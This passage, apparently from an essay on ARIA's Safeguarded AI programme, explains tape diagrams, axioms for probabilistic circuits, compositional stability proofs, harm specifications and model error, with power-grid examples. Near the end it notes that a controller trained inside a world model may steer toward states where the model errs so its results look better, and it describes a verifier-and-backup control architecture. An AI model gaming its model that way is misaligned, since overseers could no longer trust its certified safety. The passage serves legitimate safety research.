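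In one of their examples, a Knightian choice doesn't affect the answer. Your neighbours have a toddler and a teenager. You meet one of them, who is a girl, but you don't know how likely you were to meet the toddler rather than the teenager. The diagram has a grading wire for which child you met, and both of its settings give a probability of 1/2 that the other child is also a girl. If you had learned only that at least one of the children is a girl, the probability that both are girls would be 1/3.

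### Adding alternatives with tape diagrams

In an ordinary string diagram, placing two things side by side means that both are present. The notation has no direct way to show that one or the other is present, which we need to model a system whose mode of operation changes.

Suppose a power grid model tracks demand and generator status in normal operation, which together have four possible combinations. In an emergency, it tracks only which of three districts has lost power. The grid is always in one of these two modes, so the model needs 4 + 3 = 7 states. A string diagram that carries all the wires at all times, plus one for the mode, has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states, most of which don't represent additional states of the grid.

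Tape diagrams draw string diagrams inside wide bands called tapes. Wires inside the same tape are present together, as before, while tapes side by side are alternatives, of which only one is active. In the probabilistic version, a tape can split so that the system takes the upper branch with probability p and the lower branch with probability 1 − p, and tapes can later rejoin. Bonchi and Cioffo (2026), in *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams*, prove that these drawings correspond exactly to matrices whose entries are string diagrams with probabilities attached. For the two modes of the grid, one period might look like this, where each word is the name of a string diagram:

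| | From normal | From emergency |
|---|---|---|
| To normal | 0.99 · Run | 0.3 · Restore |
| To emergency | 0.01 · Shed | 0.7 · Hold |

Joining two such tapes end to end multiplies the matrices. A grid that starts in normal running is in an emergency two periods later with probability 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.0169. The product also records which events led there, either Run then Shed, with probability 0.0099, or Shed then Hold, with probability 0.007.

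Software combines the two kinds of structure, since its variables exist together while its branches exclude one another. Bonchi, Di Giorgio and Di Lavore (2025), in *A Diagrammatic Basis for Computer Programming*, use the inner diagrams for data flow and the tapes for control flow, including loops. They use the laws of these diagrams to derive the rules of Hoare logic, a classic system for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. Their diagrams show which results are possible, but not how probable they are. Bonchi and Cioffo's tapes include probabilities, but not loops or Knightian choices.

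### Rules that can prove every true equation

An engineer or AI system proposing a simpler diagram needs rules for showing that it means the same as the original. Sliding boxes around is always allowed, but it proves only the equations that hold in every semantics. Further rules, called axioms, are sound if they never equate diagrams with different meanings, and complete if every true equation can be proved by rewriting diagrams step by step.

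*A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (Piedeleu, Torres-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) gives a sound and complete set of axioms for probabilistic Boolean circuits. The wires of these circuits carry true or false, and the boxes are AND, NOT, copying, discarding and biased coin flips. Most of the axioms are familiar laws of Boolean algebra, written so that copying is explicit. For example, Boolean algebra has the law that "x and x" equals x. If x is a fair random bit and each mention of it is a new flip, "x and x" is true with probability 1/4, while x is true with probability 1/2. The diagram for the law copies a single bit into both inputs of the AND gate, so the result is true with probability 1/2 and the law holds.

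The completeness proof is a procedure for rewriting any circuit into a standard form. For a circuit with one output, it moves the coin flips until the circuit is a weighted mixture of ordinary Boolean circuits, then merges these into something like a table of the probability of "true" for each input. For several outputs, it handles the first output, then the second given the first, and so on. Two circuits with the same meaning end up in the same standard form. Because the table has a row for every possible input, twenty input wires require about a million rows, so the theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but not that it is short.

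Piedeleu and colleagues then add conditioning, using a gate that compares two wires, passes on their common value if they agree, and rejects the run if they don't. With this gate, a circuit can express John von Neumann's method for simulating a fair coin with a biased one, which is to toss the biased coin twice, start again if the results agree, and otherwise keep the first result. The extended axioms are enough to prove that this circuit equals a fair flip.

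The extended axioms ignore how often runs are rejected. For example, the earlier update on a high sensor reading raised the probability of high demand to 9/13, or about 0.69. Under these axioms, its circuit equals a single coin flip with probability 9/13, even though the circuit rejects 74% of its runs and the coin flip rejects none. This is fine for updating beliefs, but a bound on how often something happens must also account for the fraction of runs accepted.

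In *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes*, Bonchi and Cioffo (2026) translate circuits with conditioning into tapes and give complete axioms under which two circuits are equal only if their probabilities agree exactly, rejected runs included. One of the axioms is an implication rather than an equation: if two diagrams are equal after both are scaled down by the same probability, then the original diagrams are equal. For circuits without conditioning, Bonchi and Cioffo (2026), in *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams*, need only one axiom beyond those for Boolean circuits and for tapes. Sarkis and Zanasi reuse the 2024 axioms to get a complete set for circuits with Knightian bits, mainly by adding a law that choosing a Knightian bit and discarding it is the same as never choosing it.

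### From Boolean circuits to physical systems

Boolean wires can encode any finite set of values. For example, ten wires can represent 1,024 temperature levels. But twenty such quantities need 200 wires, and a table with 2²⁰⁰ rows is too large to build. Rounding also introduces an error that the axioms do not bound.

Some results deal with continuous quantities directly. *Graphical Quadratic Algebra* (Stein, Zanasi and colleagues, 2024) gives complete axioms for Gaussian maps, which multiply their inputs by fixed numbers, add a constant and add normally distributed noise. If a transformer's excess temperature each hour becomes 0.8 times its previous value, plus noise with variance 1, then after two hours it is 0.64 times the original value, plus noise with variance 0.8² × 1 + 1 = 1.64. *A Complete Diagrammatic Calculus for Conditional Gaussian Mixtures* (2025) extends the approach to models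 in which discrete variables select among Gaussian distributions. Such models are a closer match for a machine with several modes.

Real grids are harder to model with Gaussian maps, which are linear maps with normal noise. The power on a transmission line depends on the sine of the difference between the voltage angles at its ends, and a breaker trips when the current crosses a threshold, so neither fits that form. Both also happen in continuous time, whereas a Gaussian map describes a single step. For Knightian uncertainty, Liell-Cock and Staton leave infinite sets of outcomes and programs that repeat without a fixed limit to future work. A generator that runs until it breaks down, with a new unknown every hour, would need an unlimited supply of names.

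## How to connect models and check a safety claim

Different teams would model different parts of a real power grid, and someone would have to join the models and prove a safety claim about the combined model. String diagrams join boxes by running them one after another or side by side. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, argue that allowing only these two ways of joining is too restrictive.

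Part of the problem is that every box in a string diagram has inputs and outputs, but many physical connections have no direction. When two power lines meet at a substation, they share a voltage without either line sending it to the other, and the currents flowing into the junction add up to zero. Some string diagrams let wires turn back, which helps, but the probabilistic ones used for the grid so far don't allow this.

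String diagrams also hide the pattern of connection, so an engineer can't store the pattern, check it separately or reuse it with other components. Libkind and Myers point to a published Petri net in which one place has two labels only because it will later join two places in another net, so the modeller had to prepare the part for one particular connection.

String diagrams have no arrows from one system to another, which is their most important limitation for safety. Engineers need these arrows, which Libkind and Myers call maps, to say that a simple model is a coarse-grained version of a detailed one, or that one system simulates another. Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles down, are also maps.

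### Interfaces, wiring diagrams and maps

Their double operadic theory of systems separates four things:

- An interface lists what a system exposes to its surroundings and what it accepts from them.
- A wiring diagram shows how several inner interfaces connect to one another and to an outer interface.
- A system fills an interface.
- A map compares two systems, and includes a comparison of their interfaces.

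Filling a wiring diagram with systems produces a new system, which has the outer interface and can go into a larger diagram.

A Moore machine is a simple example of a system that runs in steps. It has a set of states S, a view v: S → O that gives its output in each state, and an update u: S × A → S that gives its next state from its current state and input. A wiring diagram for such machines consists of two functions. One computes the whole system's output from the components' outputs. The other computes each component's input from those outputs and the external input. To run the whole system for a step, we read every output, compute every input and then update all the components at once.

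The theory uses a double category, in which wiring diagrams are one kind of arrow and maps are the other. Its squares record which maps are compatible with which wiring. If a simple generator model is a coarse-grained version of a detailed one, and the comparison respects the wiring, then replacing the detailed generator with the simple one gives a coarse-grained version of the whole grid, without a separate proof for the grid.

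The same axioms cover several ways of joining systems. Differential equations and Markov decision processes are joined by feeding one system's outputs into another's inputs. Petri nets are joined by gluing parts together. Other systems are joined by sharing variables, as the two power lines share a voltage. ARIA asked for this last kind of join, at a common boundary, in 2024.

String diagrams are still useful here. Wiring diagrams are drawings of boxes and wires. Libkind and Myers show that they are the "free" interactions, which for directed diagrams means that they only route, copy and discard values. More general interactions can transform a signal or contain a whole extra component, which an auditor would rather see as a box. A modeller who needs delays can add them as an extra building block. A string diagram can also define the update inside a component. For example, the drawing of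 the grid with a backup generator could describe one period of a larger machine's operation.

### Stable parts can make an unstable whole

Let x and y be the voltages in two neighbouring districts, measured as deviations from normal, and let x' and y' be their rates of change:

x' = −x + ay

y' = −y + bx

Each district is stable alone, since x dies away if y stays at zero, and vice versa. Once they are connected, disturbances grow or shrink at the rates −1 ± √(ab), so with a and b positive the pair is stable only if ab is below 1. With a = b = 0.5, an equal disturbance in both districts falls to 8% of its size in five units of time. With a = b = 2, it grows 148-fold over the same time. Inspecting one district can't show whether the pair is stable, because that depends on the product of the two couplings.

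Even a stable pair can leave its safe range. With a = 4 and b = 0.2, the product is 0.8, but a disturbance of 1 in y alone pushes x up to about 1.8 before x and y die away. That would trip any equipment in the first district set to trip at 1.5.

Computer scientists have dealt with such problems since the 1980s by assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli formulated. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build this into the double operadic theory. For Moore machines, someone has to check four conditions:

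1. If a component is in a safe state and its input meets its assumption, its next state is safe.
2. In every safe state, the component's output meets its guarantee.
3. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.
4. The components' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system.

If all four hold and every component starts in a safe state, the whole system stays safe for as long as the outside world meets its assumption. Each district relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. Safe states now produce acceptable outputs now, which lead to safe states at the next step.

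We can try this on the two districts in steps of 0.1, so that the next x is 0.9x + 0.1ay. Suppose the first district's guarantee is that x stays within ±X as long as y stays within ±Y, and the second's is that y stays within ±Y as long as x stays within ±X. These guarantees hold if aY ≤ X and bX ≤ Y. For a = 4 and b = 0.2, the limits X = 4 and Y = 1 work. For a = b = 2, no positive limits work, because X would have to be at least twice Y and Y at least twice X.

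### Composing Lyapunov functions

Limits like these stop the voltages from running away, but they don't show that the voltages return to normal. For that, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at equilibrium, positive everywhere else and always falling, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It proves stability without anyone having to solve the equations. For a component with inputs, Capucci and Myers use a looser condition from control theory:

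rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − κ(φ)

Here φ is the component's Lyapunov function, κ(φ) is how fast it recovers and α(input) is the most that an input can disturb it.

Connecting components involves adding up their Lyapunov functions and checking the wiring. The disturbances that the components cause one another must be no larger than some function of the total, called the slack. The whole system is stable if, in addition, some recovery is left after subtracting the slack and the assumption about the outside world depends only on the input from outside.

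For the two districts, with a and b positive, we can use x² for the first and (a/b)y² for the second. Since 2axy is never more than x² + a²y², the rate of change of x² is at most −x² + a²y². The same step for the second district, followed by adding the two, gives

rate of change of V ≤ −V + abV = −(1 − ab)V, where V = x² + (a/b)y².

The connection uses up a fraction ab of the recovery. With a = b = 0.5, three quarters is left. With a = b = 2, the connection would require four times the recovery available, so the check correctly fails.

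The check can also fail for a stable system. With a = 2 and b = −2, a rise in x pushes y down, which pulls x back, so the pair is stable. But α records the size of a disturbance and not its direction, so these certificates again require four times the available recovery. An engineer would have to consider both districts together to find a Lyapunov function that works, such as x² + y².

In return, an engineer can replace a component with one that meets the same assumption and guarantee, and nobody has to recheck the other components or the wiring. ARIA wanted this kind of limited update when it asked for version control.

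Dalrymple records that participants at the December 2023 workshop asked whether safety proofs for components could yield a safety proof for the whole, perhaps by a "Grothendieck construction", a standard way of assembling many categories into one. Capucci and Myers use a version of that construction for Lyapunov functions, which answers part of the question. Their detailed results concern safe states and stable equilibria, whereas the programme aims to bound the probability of harm over time. Capucci and Myers hope to extend the theory to supermartingale certificates, a probabilistic counterpart of Lyapunov functions, and leave practical implementations to future work.

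### What a specification about harm certifies

The example specification in Dalrymple's thesis is about people. It requires that

P(someone is harmed under the AI controller but would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

The formula runs the world model twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. Both runs use the same random inputs ω, which might include the weather and equipment faults. Suppose that in 1% of runs lightning injures someone whatever the controller does. With a shared ω, the lightning strikes in both runs or in neither, so it never counts against the AI. With separate draws, it would strike in the AI's run but not the other 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99% of the time. That is 99 times the limit, so even a controller that did nothing would fail the check.

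Sharing ω requires more information than a table of probabilities contains. Suppose doing nothing leaves a patient on drug A, the AI switches the patient to drug B, and each drug harms one patient in a thousand. If both drugs harm the same people, the switch causes no new harm and the probability in the specification is 0. If they harm different people, the probability is 0.001, ten times the limit. The probability tables are the same in both cases, so the world model must also include what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug. A trial that gives each patient only one drug cannot provide that information.

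In the generator example, doing nothing means never starting the generator, so there is a shortfall whenever demand is high. The AI controller never causes a shortfall that would not have happened anyway. If shortfalls are the only source of harm, the probability in the specification is exactly 0, although shortfalls occur 2.9% of the time. A controller that never starts the generator also scores 0, although it has shortfalls 20% of the time, and a correct proof would certify either controller. An operator who wants fewer blackouts has to add a limit on shortfalls from any cause.

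The specification can also be too strict. It counts a run as a failure if the AI saves a thousand people in a way that harms one other person. Someone also has to define "harmed". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

### Replacing a detailed model with a simpler one

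A detailed model may be too large to prove anything about. Dalrymple and colleagues define when a simpler model can safely take its place. Let f be the dynamics of the detailed model and g those of the simpler one, and let a relation link each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if

(run f, then simplify) ⪯ (simplify, then run g).

In other words, the simpler model must allow for everything that the detailed model can do, and it may allow for more.

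Suppose that in a detailed model, a transformer's temperature can rise by at most 10 degrees an hour. A simpler model has three states: cool (below 60 degrees), warm (60 to 90) and hot (above 90). Within an hour, a cool transformer can stay cool or become warm, while a warm one can move to any state. This is enough to prove that a cool transformer will not be hot an hour later, and the result also holds for the detailed model. The simpler model can't be used to prove the same for two hours, although in the detailed model the temperature would still be below 80. This false alarm is only inconvenient, but removing it by deleting the move from warm to hot would make the abstraction unsound, because a proof could then rule out a rise from 85 to 95 degrees, which can happen.

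In the double operadic theory, an exact simplification is a map between systems. Capucci and Myers prove that if such a map goes from a detailed system to a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler system gives a certificate for the detailed one. Over-approximations like the transformer model need a looser kind of comparison. ARIA wants its theory teams to make over-approximations possible for a wide range of applications.

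### The software so far

ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) calls several digital-twin languages, including Modelica and DTDL, inadequate for probabilistic modelling, version control, and proofs about neural controllers.

The Topos Institute, where Myers works, has built CatColab, a collaborative environment for formal modelling, which Ammann lists as further reading in her thesis of May 2026. The programme also has the categorical software core that Baez described and the language alifib, whose published examples do not include a physical system. Ammann wants to go much further and build a database that checks proofs as it stores them, so that every theorem in it follows from the axioms, provided the checker is correct. Many AI agents would be able to work on separate branches of the database and merge their results.

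Ammann's thesis gives no example of a realistically sized world model specified and verified with these methods. Its main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. In HACMS, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But seL4 is a program, which is easier to model than a power grid. Ammann also notes that the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, though she expects AI to change that.

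### When the model is wrong

The strongest objection to this approach is that, however good the proofs become, the model may be false or incomplete. Physics, chemistry and biology do not provide complete rules for messy real situations. Even with complete rules, nobody could measure a city or a human body precisely enough to predict everything that matters. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal that depends on detailed biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of generally capable AI.

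Sound abstraction cannot resolve this objection, because it only compares one model with another. Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifying models as sound abstractions of the laws of physics, but they expect this to require an immense amount of computation. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells.

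Their main reply is that model error can be quantified. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error chance of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, that probability is at least about 90.5%. The formula is not the weak point, because even if errors at different steps are related, adding up their probabilities still gives at least 90%.

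The weak point is ε, which Dalrymple and colleagues assume rather than derive. To keep the risk from model error below one in ten thousand over 100 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. Showing this by observation, with 95% confidence, takes about three million steps without an error. At one step an hour, that is more than 340 years at a single site. Many sites could share the work, but the result would apply only if future conditions resembled the test conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary testing for relying on that assumption. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. A controller trained inside the model may steer towards states where the model is wrong, if the errors there make its results look better.

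They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI only needs to be right about the plan it carries out, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model may also be unreadable to any auditor. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

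Monitoring the system while it runs can reduce the dependence on ε, and Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the system for shorter periods. An error chance of 0.001 per step leaves 99% of the guarantee after 10 steps. But ten such periods in a row bring it back down to 90.5%, unless the checks between them catch errors in the model.

Dalrymple's thesis also describes a stricter arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a verifier must confirm that a backup controller could very probably still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The model then has to be right only about the next action and the recovery from it, rather than about everything the AI might do over several years. This works only where there is a safe state to return to. A driverless car can usually reach one by pulling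 over, but a doctor cannot take back a drug that the patient has already swallowed.
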